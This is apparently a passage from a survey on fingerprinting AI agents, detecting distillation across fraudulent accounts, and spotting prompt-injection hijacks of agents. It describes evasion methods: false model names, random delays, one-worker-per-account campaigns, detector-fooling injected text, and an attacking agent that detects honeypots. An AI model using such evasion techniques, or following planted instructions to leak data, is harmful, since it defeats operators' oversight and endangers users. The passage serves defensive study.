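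Timing was the strongest evidence, especially how long a model paused and how much its pauses varied. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran three models on two different serving programs to check whether the classifier was recognising the servers instead of the models. A classifier trained on one program still scored 83% to 84% on the other. Identification also needs a fairly long visit. The average score rose from 27% after 10 recorded events to 56% after 50 and 72% after 100.

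Classifiers do much worse outside the conditions they were trained on. With six models, a classifier trained on one harness scored between 10% and 21% on another, where guessing would give about 17%. Training on both harnesses brought the score back to between 74% and 81%. A classifier trained on one task scored 41% to 56% on a different task on the same site, and one trained on one site scored 26% to 30% on the other. There is therefore no general fingerprint of how a model browses, though this matters less to a large website, which can collect its own examples.

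Wang and colleagues get much higher accuracy from their fuller view. They give a coding agent three small programming jobs, each in two versions. The first tests whether the agent checks its work, the second how it responds to a temporary test failure, and the third what it does when a test contradicts the instructions. Models can reach the same result in recognisably different ways. In one example, DeepSeek V4-Pro inspected and edited a file and then replied, Kimi K2.7 reread the file after editing it, and MiniMax M3 looked up related code and ran the tests. The software turns the six runs into 272 measurements and compares them with 15 earlier sets of runs per model. It picked the correct model out of 24 in 91% to 99% of cases, depending on the harness. *AgentTrace* (2026) also tests the agent, giving it awkward text to copy into a tool call and identifying the model from how it repairs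 the resulting errors.

Like Bruckner's one-word questions, CAPTA identifies an agent by its preferences instead of its working habits. It resembles a CAPTCHA, the test websites use to tell humans from programs, but it asks multiple-choice questions with no right answer, such as which colour of the rainbow to pick. Yan and colleagues recorded how often each model picks each option, and they identify an agent as the model most likely to have given its answers.

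CAPTA identified 25 models with 99.0% accuracy from ten questions when the team queried the models directly. A more realistic test combined seven models with four agent products, using one set of reference answers for all four products. Accuracy was 94.1% after ten answers and 99.7% after thirty. It was lowest for Claude Sonnet 5 in OpenClaw, at 67.1% after ten answers. OpenClaw adds a warning that outside content is untrusted, and Yan and colleagues suspect that this changes the model's choices.

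| Study | Candidates | What the observer sees | Accuracy | New harness | New task | Models outside the library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues, models | 15 | Input to a decoy server | 90–92% (style alone 36–54%) | 90–92% | 91–92% | Not measured |
| Pasquini and colleagues, harnesses | 4 | Requests to a decoy server | 92% | Not measured | Not measured | Not applicable |
| Trace | 7 | Shell commands on a decoy | 98% | No | No | No |
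| Lugoloobi and colleagues | 14 | Clicks, scrolling, keys, timing | 73–79% (average F1) | About chance (6 models) | 41–56% | Weak |
| Wang and colleagues | 24 | Full record of set tasks | 91–99% | Not tested | Not tested | About 80% (balanced) |
| Yan and colleagues, direct queries | 25 | Chosen options | 99.0% | Not applicable | Not applicable | 90% rejected |
| Yan and colleagues, agents | 7 | Chosen options | 94.1%, then 99.7% | Yes, same figures | About 99% | Not tested |

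The accuracy figures can't be ranked against each other, partly because they depend heavily on the number of candidate models. On one of the Wikipedia tasks, the browser classifier's average score fell from 97% with two candidates to 78% with fourteen. Many more models than that may visit a real website or honeypot, including some that nobody has recorded.

Results are weaker for unrecorded models. Wang and colleagues kept 16 models in their library and tested four others. Their method accepted and correctly named 71% to 76% of samples from the known models, and wrongly accepted 12% to 15% of samples from the unknown ones. (The 80% in the table is the average of the first rate and the share of unknown samples rejected.) CAPTA did better with 20 known models, five unknown ones and thirty questions, rejecting 89.9% of the unknown cases and identifying 94.7% of the known ones. Seed-2.0-Lite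 was the easiest model for the browser classifier to identify when known, but on three of the four tasks the classifier did worse than chance at recognising it as unknown.

### What happens when an agent hides its identity?

Pasquini and colleagues tested the simplest form of concealment by instructing six models never to reveal their names and to give a particular false name instead. The agents gave the false name in 92% of runs, and the accuracy of identification by declared name fell from 95% to 8%. The combined method's accuracy fell just as far because it accepts any valid name. Identification by writing style was hardly affected, with 77% accuracy compared with 81% for the same models without the instruction.

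The team suggests trusting a declared name only if the library has a template for that model, and otherwise relying on style. This raised accuracy under the false-name instruction from 8% to 79%. However, all three false names belonged to models outside the library, so the rule was bound to reject them. The rule would accept a false name that belonged to a model in the library. A defender could treat a mismatch between the declared name and the writing style as suspicious, but style is not reliable enough for that to work well. The 77% figure also comes from favourable conditions, since the library already covered all six models, their harnesses and the task. Across all 15 models, style alone reached at most 54%.

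Wang and colleagues also told six models to hide or change their identity. Accuracy stayed at 100% in one harness and fell from 97.2% to 91.7% in another. This is roughly to be expected, because the measurements leave out model names and rely heavily on actions. In a second test, they altered the agent's final reply but left its tool calls, intermediate messages and code unchanged, and accuracy did not change.

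In both studies, the disguise mainly affected what the agent said about itself. An attacker could have another model rewrite all of the agent's text before it reaches the target, and the defender would be reading the second model's style. Neither study tested this. They also did not test agents that pass work between several models, or a model trained to imitate another, both of which Wang and colleagues name as open problems. Rewriting the text would not by itself defeat the harness probes, but an attacker can change a harness's settings, or edit its code if it is open source.

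The browser study comes closer to testing a change in behaviour. Lugoloobi and colleagues added random delays between actions, which sharply reduced the accuracy of a classifier trained on normal sessions. In another test, they told four models to follow a fixed shopping procedure, and the classifier's average score fell from 92% to 44%. Retraining on disguised sessions largely undid the effect of the delays and raised the score for the fixed procedure to 96%, so the models evidently still behaved differently under the same disguise. But retraining requires examples of each known model using that disguise, which a defender doesn't have when the disguise is new. The attacker can also change the disguise again after the defender retrains.

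An attacker might avoid the test. Pasquini and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacking agent called Rouxii identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions included clues to look for, and in 19% without them. An agent that leaves a honeypot early provides little to fingerprint. CAPTA has a similar problem with agents that refuse to answer or give misleading answers. Yan and colleagues suggest mixing CAPTA's questions with real CAPTCHA challenges, but they have not tested whether this helps. An agent could also pick its options at random, which would reveal nothing about its model's preferences.

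For now, these methods work best on attackers who haven't tried to hide or have only changed the name. That may include many real attackers, such as the one whose campaign left log files exposed. These methods give much weaker evidence about a skilled attacker who expects to be fingerprinted.

### Websites that single out agents

The same methods raise a privacy problem when the agent is working for an ordinary user. Yan and colleagues cite DataDome, a company that detects automated traffic, which counted more than 6.6 billion requests from AI agents in one month of the second quarter of 2026. Any site receiving such requests could try to work out which model made them.

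Lugoloobi and colleagues describe several ways to misuse this knowledge. A site could choose a prompt injection known to work on the visiting model, or block particular models for commercial reasons. It could send an expensive model confusing pages that make it reason for longer, at the user's cost. It could also show false product information to only one model, so an auditor using a different model would not see it.

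Neither team measured how much damage such targeting would do. The early AgentDojo results suggest that knowing the model adds little to a generic attack, so the danger depends on whether the site has attacks that work especially well against particular models. But a site needs only a reasonably accurate guess at the model to block it or show it different prices.

Users have few ways to notice that their agent is being identified. A script that records clicks gives the agent no direct sign of it. In CAPTA's tests, agents that contacted the service directly sometimes asked for approval before answering its questions. When the service came packaged as a ready-made add-on, all 28 combinations of agent and model answered without asking the user or raising a security warning. The user also pays for the tokens used to answer, about 5 to 14 cents for ten to thirty questions at the highest prices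 among the tested models.

Knowing the model does not reveal who the user is, since thousands of people may use the same one. An unusual combination of model and harness reveals more, because a site could use it to link visits the user expected to be separate. Browser fingerprinting already works this way with unusual combinations of fonts and settings. Random delays offer some protection against a site that hasn't prepared for them, but a site with enough examples can retrain its classifier in about three seconds.

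## Can a provider detect misuse spread across many accounts?

Providers have detected misuse spread across many accounts when it was large and repetitive, but nearly all the public evidence comes from providers describing campaigns they caught. A provider sees far more than a website or a decoy server does, including every prompt and answer, payment details, network addresses and the time of each request. It is still hard to work out which accounts belong together. The best-documented cases are distillation campaigns, in which a laboratory copies a model through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

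### Weak evidence adds up

*DistillGuard* (2026) points out that a single distillation query looks the same to the provider as a legitimate one. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that any company might send, telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Signs of copying include repetition across accounts and prompts that all target a narrow skill valuable for training another model.

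Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, uses a simple rule for how such evidence accumulates. If each request differs from ordinary traffic by a small amount ε, measured in standard deviations, then *v* requests together stand out by about

$$z \approx \varepsilon\sqrt{v}$$

Suppose ε is 0.1. An account with 100 requests reaches a *z* of 1, which is unremarkable. But 100 such accounts pooled together contain 10,000 requests and reach a *z* of 10, which chance would practically never produce. To keep every account below a *z* of 3, a campaign could send at most 900 requests through each, so 16 million requests would take about 18,000 accounts. Padding helps the campaign too. If half of its requests are unrelated to copying, the average signal halves and the provider needs four times as many requests to reach the same *z*. (The 0.1 is only an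 illustration, and the calculation treats requests as independent.)

Early detectors did not pool queries across accounts. PRADA (Juuti and colleagues, 2019) monitors consecutive queries and raises an alarm when their distribution departs from that of ordinary users. SEAT (2021) uses a trained measure of similarity to find suspicious accounts. Both assume that one account contains the whole attack, according to *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026). An attacker can therefore evade them by splitting the queries among accounts that each look harmless, as *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) notes.

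One newer approach compares a whole window of incoming traffic with earlier windows known to be benign. It doesn't depend on single accounts, but when a window triggers an alarm, the provider still has to work out which accounts to ban. In an earlier test by Khilar, a content-based detector flagged only 12% to 31% of a campaign's accounts, though 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign.

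### Three campaigns against Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic attributed campaigns of over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Spread evenly over the roughly 24,000 accounts, that is about 700 exchanges each. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* that the campaigns lasted from weeks to months. A busy software developer could easily send 700 requests in that time.

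The accounts' behaviour revealed that they belonged to coordinated campaigns. Their prompts differed from normal use in volume, structure and focus, and all three operations concentrated on reasoning, tool use and coding. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns, which suggested that a program was distributing work among them. Some of the prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and others asked it to grade answers against a rubric, both of which produce training data. Moonshot's operation was harder to recognise as a single campaign because it used several types of account and several routes to the model.

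The metadata Anthropic used to identify the laboratories led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic used request metadata and infrastructure, then checked the timing against MiniMax's public product roadmap. Anthropic did not specify which attributions its industry partners had corroborated.

Anthropic listed shared payment methods, along with timing and identical patterns, as evidence that DeepSeek's accounts were working together, so an outsider can't tell whether behaviour alone would have linked them.

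The campaigns also continued as Anthropic banned accounts. One proxy network, a service that resells access to models, ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Although MiniMax was responding to a product rather than a defence, the change means that a campaign's recent behaviour may be a poor guide to what it does next.

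In February, Anthropic did not publish a false positive rate for its detectors, an estimate of how many campaigns it had missed, or the effect of its bans on the volume extracted. Klein told Fox News there was no immediate "silver bullet" and that the company could not measure precisely how much the laboratories' models had improved.

It is hard for any provider to measure how accurate its detector is. *Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) simulated users and coordinated campaigns to produce traffic with known labels, then trained a detector on it. The detector scored 0.993 against the true labels, on a scale that combines the share of attacks it finds with how often its alarms are right (1 is perfect). It scored only 0.313 against the labels a real safety team would have, which count a correct alarm about an undiscovered campaign as a mistake. The 0.993 is weak evidence about real traffic,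 which is messier than a simulation, but the gap shows how badly a provider could misjudge its own detector.

### What other companies and governments said

OpenAI had made similar accusations eleven days earlier, in a letter of 12 February to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes the letter, in which OpenAI described Chinese companies using third-party routers and unauthorised resellers to get round access restrictions. Google also published a report on distillation in 2026.

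DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered Anthropic's accusations. China later rejected the US claims and threatened countermeasures if Washington used them to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Critics also note that the American companies themselves face accusations of training on other people's work without permission. That complaint is fair, but it has no bearing on whether the accounts were coordinated. A bigger problem for the evidence is that Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and holds most of the logs.

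In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory that supports the accusations. It names the three companies from February plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). The advisory contains some careless errors. For example, it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although both came out later in 2025.

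Its advice on detection is more useful. The agencies tell providers to look for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, subscriptions used far more than their price would suggest, and throughput on the scale of a large business. They also report that campaigns automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks one, so they recommend comparing activity across model providers, cloud platforms and resellers. A third recommendation, to alter the answers given to suspected distillers, has less support. *DistillGuard* tested nine configurations of defences that work on a model's output and found that most gave limited protection against even the simplest attacker.

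### Larger campaigns, and some quieter ones

By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven laboratories, the largest to Alibaba. In a June letter to two senators, reported by TweakTown, Anthropic said that campaign involved 28.8 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives a figure of over 151 million for May to July, which partly overlaps with the period the letter covers.

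Dividing the requests by the accounts and days shows how differently these operations spread their traffic.

| Operation | Requests | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | About 850 |
| Zhipu, extracting reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Alibaba, June letter | 28.8 million | Nearly 25,000 | 45 days | About 26 |
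| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot, relaying customers | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |

An account that sends 850 requests a day should attract attention by itself. Anthropic says that Moonshot silently forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as coming from its Kimi models. This relay is much harder to spot from content or volume, because the prompts were real people's questions, at about six per account per day. Moonshot also saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

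The later cases include clearer reactions to defences. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Another laboratory sent over 12,000 test requests, each trying a different way to obtain Claude's reasoning, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked. After safeguards spoiled its attempts on Anthropic's Fable model, Zhipu switched to an older Claude model and to another company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. Anthropic now tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against them together, and it can require users to verify their identity.

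Anthropic estimated in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) that new methods had reduced distillers' data harvest by around 90% to 99%. This is the first public figure for the effect of its defences, but account linking was only one of those defences. Anthropic had also restricted how records of Claude's reasoning could move between accounts, trained classifiers to block attempts to extract those records, and begun charging for some blocked requests. It banned tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of their starting a campaign. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the reduction came from the bans.

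KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes that the estimate also counts only reasoning extracted on Anthropic's own platform. It would therefore miss a distiller who moved to another provider, as Zhipu partly did. Zhipu did not immediately reply to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

Anthropic reported a false positive rate below 0.1%, which the Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* attributes to the classifier that blocks extraction. The rate may therefore not apply to decisions about which accounts belong together. Even a rate this low could produce many false alarms because there are so many legitimate requests.

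### Linking accounts by their timing

Providers have not explained how their account-linking tools work. Khilar offers a public method that uses only the time each request arrives and the time its answer finishes, not the content of either.

The method relies on how campaign software usually works. A fixed number of programs, called workers, each send a request, wait for the full answer and then send another. A separate piece of code, the dispatcher, decides which account each request goes through. Suppose eight workers share 40 accounts. At most eight accounts can be busy at once, and that number stays fairly steady because a worker that finishes on one account soon starts on another. The number of busy accounts would vary much more if they belonged to 40 unrelated customers.

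Khilar measures this with the occupancy ratio

$$R = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(N)}{\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(X_i)}$$

where *X*<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of requests in progress on account *i*, and *N* is the total across the group. If the accounts are independent, the variances simply add up and *R* is 1. Now suppose that *K* workers are each busy a fraction *p* of the time and pick among *M* accounts at random. The variance of the total is *Kp*(1 − *p*), and the separate variances add up to *Kp*(1 − *p*/*M*), so

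$$R = \frac{1-p}{1-p/M}$$

The number of workers cancels out. With 40 accounts and workers that are busy 80% of the time, *R* is about 0.2, far below the value independent customers would produce.

The method's main use is to rank accounts by how well their timing fits that of a few accounts a content alarm has already flagged. Given 20% of a campaign's accounts and 20 minutes of traffic, it ranked a random campaign account above a random unrelated one 92% to 100% of the time for several kinds of dispatcher. For others, including those that go through the accounts in a fixed order, the figure was between 64% and 81%. For agents that pause to use tools, the ranking was no better than chance.

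A good ranking can still place many innocent accounts near the top. In one test, where a dispatcher picked accounts at random, Khilar took as many top-ranked accounts as the campaign contained, and only 72% of them belonged to it. Timing also cannot distinguish a campaign from an honest company that spreads its work over several accounts. When Khilar included such a company, the method grouped its accounts almost perfectly. A provider would need other evidence before banning anyone.

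On real traffic from Chutes, a service that runs AI models, the detectors correctly classified 10 of 11 simulated campaigns that Khilar had inserted. They also found two groups, of 46 and 56 real accounts, that appeared to share a dispatcher. However, they flagged up to 4% of randomly chosen groups, and a search for inserted campaigns failed when it had no accounts to start from.

An attacker who knew about the method could not hide a rotating dispatcher by adding random delays of up to 30 seconds. But if each worker keeps to one account, its traffic looks exactly like that of an honest customer running a long job, and Khilar proves that no timing test can tell the two apart. Keeping to one account does not reduce the attacker's throughput when usage limits are loose. When limits are tight and the attacker can run only a few workers at once, throughput falls to between 55% and 61%. Each account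 also receives more of the requests, which helps a content detector. A campaign can avoid both timing and content detection only by using a very large number of accounts, with one worker on each.

### Copying without a suspicious account

Some laboratories buy logged conversations instead of querying the model through their own accounts. Anthropic says that SenseTime trained on Claude conversations bought from data vendors, who got them from applications and routing services that had logged their users' conversations. It also accuses MiniMax of setting up its own proxy service through a shell company, apparently to collect such data. The users may be ordinary people with no part in the copying, so a provider has little to detect in their behaviour.

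The copied model may still contain evidence of distillation. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) looks for it in the suspect model's behaviour alone. *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026) instead trains comparison models, known as shadow models, to calibrate a statistical test of whether a suspect model learned from the provider's outputs. In a small trial, the test identified every distilled model and produced no false positives. However, it assumes that the suspect's developer used the same training procedure as the investigator, and that all the exchanges under examination were in the suspect's training data. A provider investigating a rival would rarely know whether either assumption holds. Training the shadow models could also be very expensive for a model the size of Claude.

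## Can unusual behaviour reveal a hijacked agent?

Unusual behaviour can reveal a hijacked agent in tests, sometimes very reliably. In everyday use hijacks are probably rare, and if so, most alarms from current detectors would be false. Detecting a hijack means monitoring a known agent rather than identifying an unknown one. *A Survey on Device Behavior Fingerprinting* (Sánchez Sánchez, Jorquera Valero and colleagues, 2020) makes the same distinction for physical devices, describing some fingerprints that identify a device and others that record its normal behaviour so that attacks and faults stand out.

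### Normal behaviour as short sequences

The method began with ordinary programs. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues recorded programs' system calls, which are requests to the operating system, for example to open a file. They noted which calls followed which within a short window and counted any unfamiliar combination as a mismatch. This needs no examples of attacks, so it can in principle catch previously unseen attacks.

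The same method works on tool calls. Suppose the office assistant normally makes six calls: list files, read file, read file, write report, request review, send email. With a window of three calls, the software records what comes one and two places after each call.

| Tool call | One place later | Two places later |
|---|---|---|
| List files | Read file | Read file |
| Read file | Read file, write report | Write report, request review |
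| Write report | Request review | Send email |
| Request review | Send email | Nothing |
| Send email | Nothing | Nothing |

Now a planted instruction makes the agent email the archive straight after reading the second file, before continuing with the report. The run has seven calls, which gives 11 pairs to check. Four of them are missing from the table, because the agent had never sent an email so soon after reading a file, or made another call after sending one. The mismatch rate is 4/11, or 36%.

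A harmless run can also look odd. If the user asks the agent to send the finished report to a second person, the extra email causes two mismatches out of 11, or 18%. To avoid a false alarm, the operator can collect more normal runs until second emails are part of the baseline, or set the alarm threshold above 18%. A different injection that changed only the address on the usual email would score zero, because the method ignores arguments, the details the agent fills in for each call.

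Forrest and colleagues tested the method mainly on sendmail, a Unix mail program. They sent 112 test messages, which produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 entries in the table of normal pairs. Almost no new entries appeared after the first 3,000 calls. With a window of six, other programs had mismatch rates of about 5% to 32% against sendmail's baseline. Successful attacks on sendmail and a printing program scored between 0.3% and 4.2% against the attacked program's own baseline. A harmless fault, in which two accounts forwarded mail to each other in a loop, scored 1.8%, more than some of the attacks. The team set no alarm threshold and used artificial messages instead of real mail, so the study gives no false positive rate.

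### Harm that fits the baseline

Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, asked whether an attacker who knew how a detector worked could evade it. They trained pH, a detector based on Forrest's method, on two days of downloads from a file server, and it caught an existing attack on that server. They then used a search program to look for a sequence of calls that would do similar harm but that pH would accept as normal. Within a few hours they found one with no mismatches, so a stricter alarm threshold would not have caught it.

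The baseline still limited Wagner and Soto's attack. Three of the calls in the original attack could not appear in any sequence that pH accepted as normal, so they had to replace them with a different harmful action. They recommend a smaller, more precise baseline because it would have left them fewer choices, and they also recommend checking the calls' arguments. But a narrower definition of normal also flags more harmless runs.

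Their experiment covered one attack, one program and one detector. They checked the sequence against a model of normal behaviour but did not build a working attack around it. They also assumed that an attacker can roughly predict the baseline. This is reasonable for standard software, because the same version with the same settings behaves similarly on different machines.

### Why agents are harder to model

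The mimicry result applies only partly to agents. Wagner and Soto's attacker has taken over the program and can make it issue any call. Someone who plants a prompt injection controls only text, and the model still selects which calls to make, so an exact sequence is harder to arrange. But the attacker may not need an exact sequence, because if the agent's job includes sending email, one email to the wrong address can be enough.

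An agent's baseline is less stable than a program's. Forrest and colleagues expected programs to behave consistently because their code doesn't change and makes system calls at fixed points. But two runs of an agent on the same task may take different paths, and a new task may need a path that nobody has recorded.

Agents' behaviour is still somewhat regular. The agents studied in *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) used only 6 to 42 kinds of action. A single automaton, here a map of which action can follow which, fitted the runs of four chat models on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The tools, tasks and prompts seem to have shaped the order of actions more than the model did, so an operator who changes the model may not have to discard the whole baseline. However, a map loose enough to fit four models may also fit many hijacked runs. A new model can also take the same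 steps in different proportions or at a different pace. In the browsing study by Lugoloobi and colleagues, pauses helped considerably in telling models apart. Some change is therefore likely after an update, and an alarm alone won't show whether the update or an attacker caused it.

Time of day is also less useful. A login at three in the morning may suggest that someone has stolen an employee's password, but an agent may have legitimate work at any hour. In guidance for companies, Gee Rittenhouse of AWS (Amazon's cloud business) and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute (a security training organisation) warn that detection models built for human users do not carry over to agents. For instance, an older system will flag a coding agent as suspicious for starting many processes at once.

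Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* advises companies to start with the highest-risk agents and collect at least 30 days of data before tuning detection rules. The riskiest agents therefore run for at least that long without a tuned detector. The article points out that a rule refusing every tool call unless the policy permits it also works during this period, because it needs no baseline.

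A thirty-day baseline may also be the wrong length. If it is recorded in spring, it won't include the agent's work on end-of-year accounts, and the provider may change the model before the thirty days are over. If an attacker hijacks the agent in the second week and nobody notices, the hijacked runs become part of the baseline, and similar runs will look normal later.

### What recent detectors achieve

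Recent detectors use more than the order of calls. *TraceAegis* (2025) checks for steps in the wrong order and steps that don't fit together in meaning. Many others also learn from labelled examples of hijacks, which Forrest's method did not need.

*DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) reports the best figures, from a small neural network trained on the AgentDrift collection. The network reads each tool call with its arguments and result, and checks whether the agent is contacting anyone outside the user's known contacts. On 1,722 test runs, it caught 98.5% of the hijacks and flagged 1.5% of the benign runs. It flagged 2.9% of the "hard negatives", harmless runs designed to look suspicious, but none of the 218 runs in which the agent had resisted an injection. In 98.7% of hijacked runs, it found the exact step where the planted text came in, so an operator would know where to start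 undoing the damage. However, a language model wrote all of these runs, and none is longer than 11 steps.

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, tested several detectors on two benchmarks. On RAS-Eval, where attackers tamper with a tool's inputs or outputs, one of the best detectors caught 92.7% of attacks and flagged 7.1% of benign sessions. On ATBench, which has over 2,000 tools and subtler attacks, the best-ranking detector caught 61.3% of attacks and flagged 21.1% of benign sessions. Tool names and other metadata helped little without the content of the calls. In one test, a detector that read the content still caught just 36.8% of the 57 attacks that changed only the arguments. The RAS-Eval figures may somewhat overstate how well the detectors work, because all the attacks targeted one model while the benign sessions came from eight, so a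 detector could partly be recognising that model's style.

*Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) introduces Praetor, the most direct successor to Forrest's work, for agents with a narrow job. Praetor learns which tool may follow the previous few and the normal range of arguments for each call. It stops any call outside that profile before it takes effect, whereas the other detectors described here read the record of a finished run. In three structured workflows, attacks succeeded 2.2% of the time with Praetor, compared with 12.8% with a tool that checks each call in isolation. Praetor also made 2.0% of harmless tasks fail. Dang assumes that the training runs contain no attacks and expects more failures for agents with open-ended work.

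AlignmentCheck, which Meta released, needs no baseline. A language model reads the user's request and the agent's actions so far, then judges whether the latest step serves a purpose other than the user's request. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* reports tests of it on recorded AgentDojo runs, 2,294 of them hijacked and 392 benign. The false positive rate depended heavily on which model did the judging.

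| Detector | Test data | Hijacks caught | Harmless runs flagged | Attacker adapted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinjari and Saint-Germain | AgentDrift | 98.5% | 1.5% (hard negatives 2.9%) | No |
| Zavrak | RAS-Eval | 92.7% | 7.1% | No |
| Zavrak | ATBench | 61.3% | 21.1% | No |
| Dang | Agent Security Bench, three workflows | 2.2% of attacks succeeded | 2.0% of tasks failed | Yes |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | No |
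| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | No |

### A million sessions

Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions and attackers hijack 100 of them. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate catches 90 hijacks. It also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. At ten minutes per alarm, checking them all would take one analyst about 1,700 hours, most of a working year.

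In general, the share of alarms that are real, which researchers call precision, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

where *π* is the share of sessions that attackers hijack, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false positive rate. When *π* is tiny, a better detection rate hardly helps. Catching all 100 hijacks would add ten true alarms to a pile of 10,000 false ones. For 90% of the alarms to be real, the detector could raise only ten false alarms in the whole million, a false positive rate of about 0.001%.

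None of the detectors in the table comes close. With Pinjari and Saint-Germain's figures for hijacked and benign runs, the same million sessions would produce about 15,000 false alarms and 98 or 99 true ones, so about 0.6% of alarms would be real.

Even confirming that a detector had reached a false-alarm rate of 0.001% would be hard. If it raises no false alarms in *n* harmless sessions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence), so the operator would need about 300,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm. An agent that handles 1,000 sessions a day would take ten months to produce them. After the recommended 30 days with no false alarms, the operator could conclude only that the rate was below about 0.01%.

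This problem is hard to see in most published tests because they contain so many attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* audits eleven evaluations, in which attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. None of them varied that share. The paper's own experiments assume that attackers hijack 2% of sessions, 200 times as many as in the example above. Even then, only 23.8% of the alarms from a detector that reads the sequence of tools would be real. For a simpler detector the figure was 7.6%, ranging from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on how many harmless runs looked suspicious.

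### New tools and new data

A detector may also score highly because it has learned the quirks of a benchmark. The same experiments included a detector that looks only at the words in a run. Given one hijacked and one harmless run from AgentDrift, it scored the hijacked one higher 99.9% of the time. On AgentDojo, it did so 52.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A rebuilt version of Pinjari and Saint-Germain's design fell from 99.8% to 48.1%. Both did well on AgentDojo after training on other tasks from that benchmark, so detectors can learn to recognise hijacked runs there.

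They had probably learned how AgentDrift's runs were written. The text "2026", for example, appears in 74.2% of the benign training runs but only 4.6% of the attacked ones. AgentDojo has a similar flaw, with five fixed phrases that appear in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in none of the benign ones. Pinjari and Saint-Germain acknowledge that looking up which fictional user and company a run involves is enough to classify 86.9% of their test runs correctly. They argue that this can't explain how well their detector finds the exact step of an attack, but it does make the 98.5% less convincing.

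AlignmentCheck performed much better. With Llama, it scored the hijacked run higher 93.0% of the time on AgentDojo, without training on either benchmark. It checks whether an action serves the user's request, a test that makes sense for any agent. But Meta had evaluated it on AgentDojo before, so the result may overstate its performance. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, it flagged 3.8% of the harmless runs in AgentDojo but 31.3% of those in AgentDrift.

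New tools cause a more ordinary kind of drift. When the experimenters hid every tool's name from the sequence detector, to simulate tools it had never seen, its false positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. Few operators replace every tool at once, but the detector got gradually worse as the share of unfamiliar tools increased. Hiding some tool names during training kept the false positive rate between about 5% and 7%, although the detector still became worse at telling hijacked runs from harmless ones.

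### When the attacker knows the detector

Dang's evaluation was the only one of the eleven in the audit to test attackers who adapt. A program assembled 1,000 data-theft sequences, and Praetor accepted the order of 14. Its argument checks stopped all 14, but with so few cases, the attacks' true success rate against these checks could be as high as 23%. Other attacks that used rewording evaded the argument checks 18% of the time.

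Detectors that learn from superficial cues are easier to fool. In the AgentDrift experiments, altering one superficial feature of the planted text, without changing the agent's actions, cut the sequence detector's detection rate from 68.2% to zero and that of the rebuilt version of Pinjari and Saint-Germain's design from 79.6% to 53.1%. Nobody checked whether the altered text would still hijack an agent, so these figures show the detectors' weakness, not whether a complete attack would succeed.

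Dang concludes that sensitive arguments need an exact list of permitted values, since a learned range can accept near matches. With such a list, the office assistant can't email a stranger, however normal the rest of the run looks. The list is much harder to write for an agent whose job is to contact new people.

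## How does a mediator decide whether to allow an action?

A mediator compares each proposed action with the permissions for the current task and with what the agent has already done. About the simplest policy is an exact list of permitted values, which Dang recommends for sensitive arguments. Other policies limit how often an agent may do something, or remove a permission partway through a run.

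### From tool call to decision

Suppose an agent that handles a company's expenses proposes to pay a stationery supplier $180. The mediator intercepts the call before any money moves.

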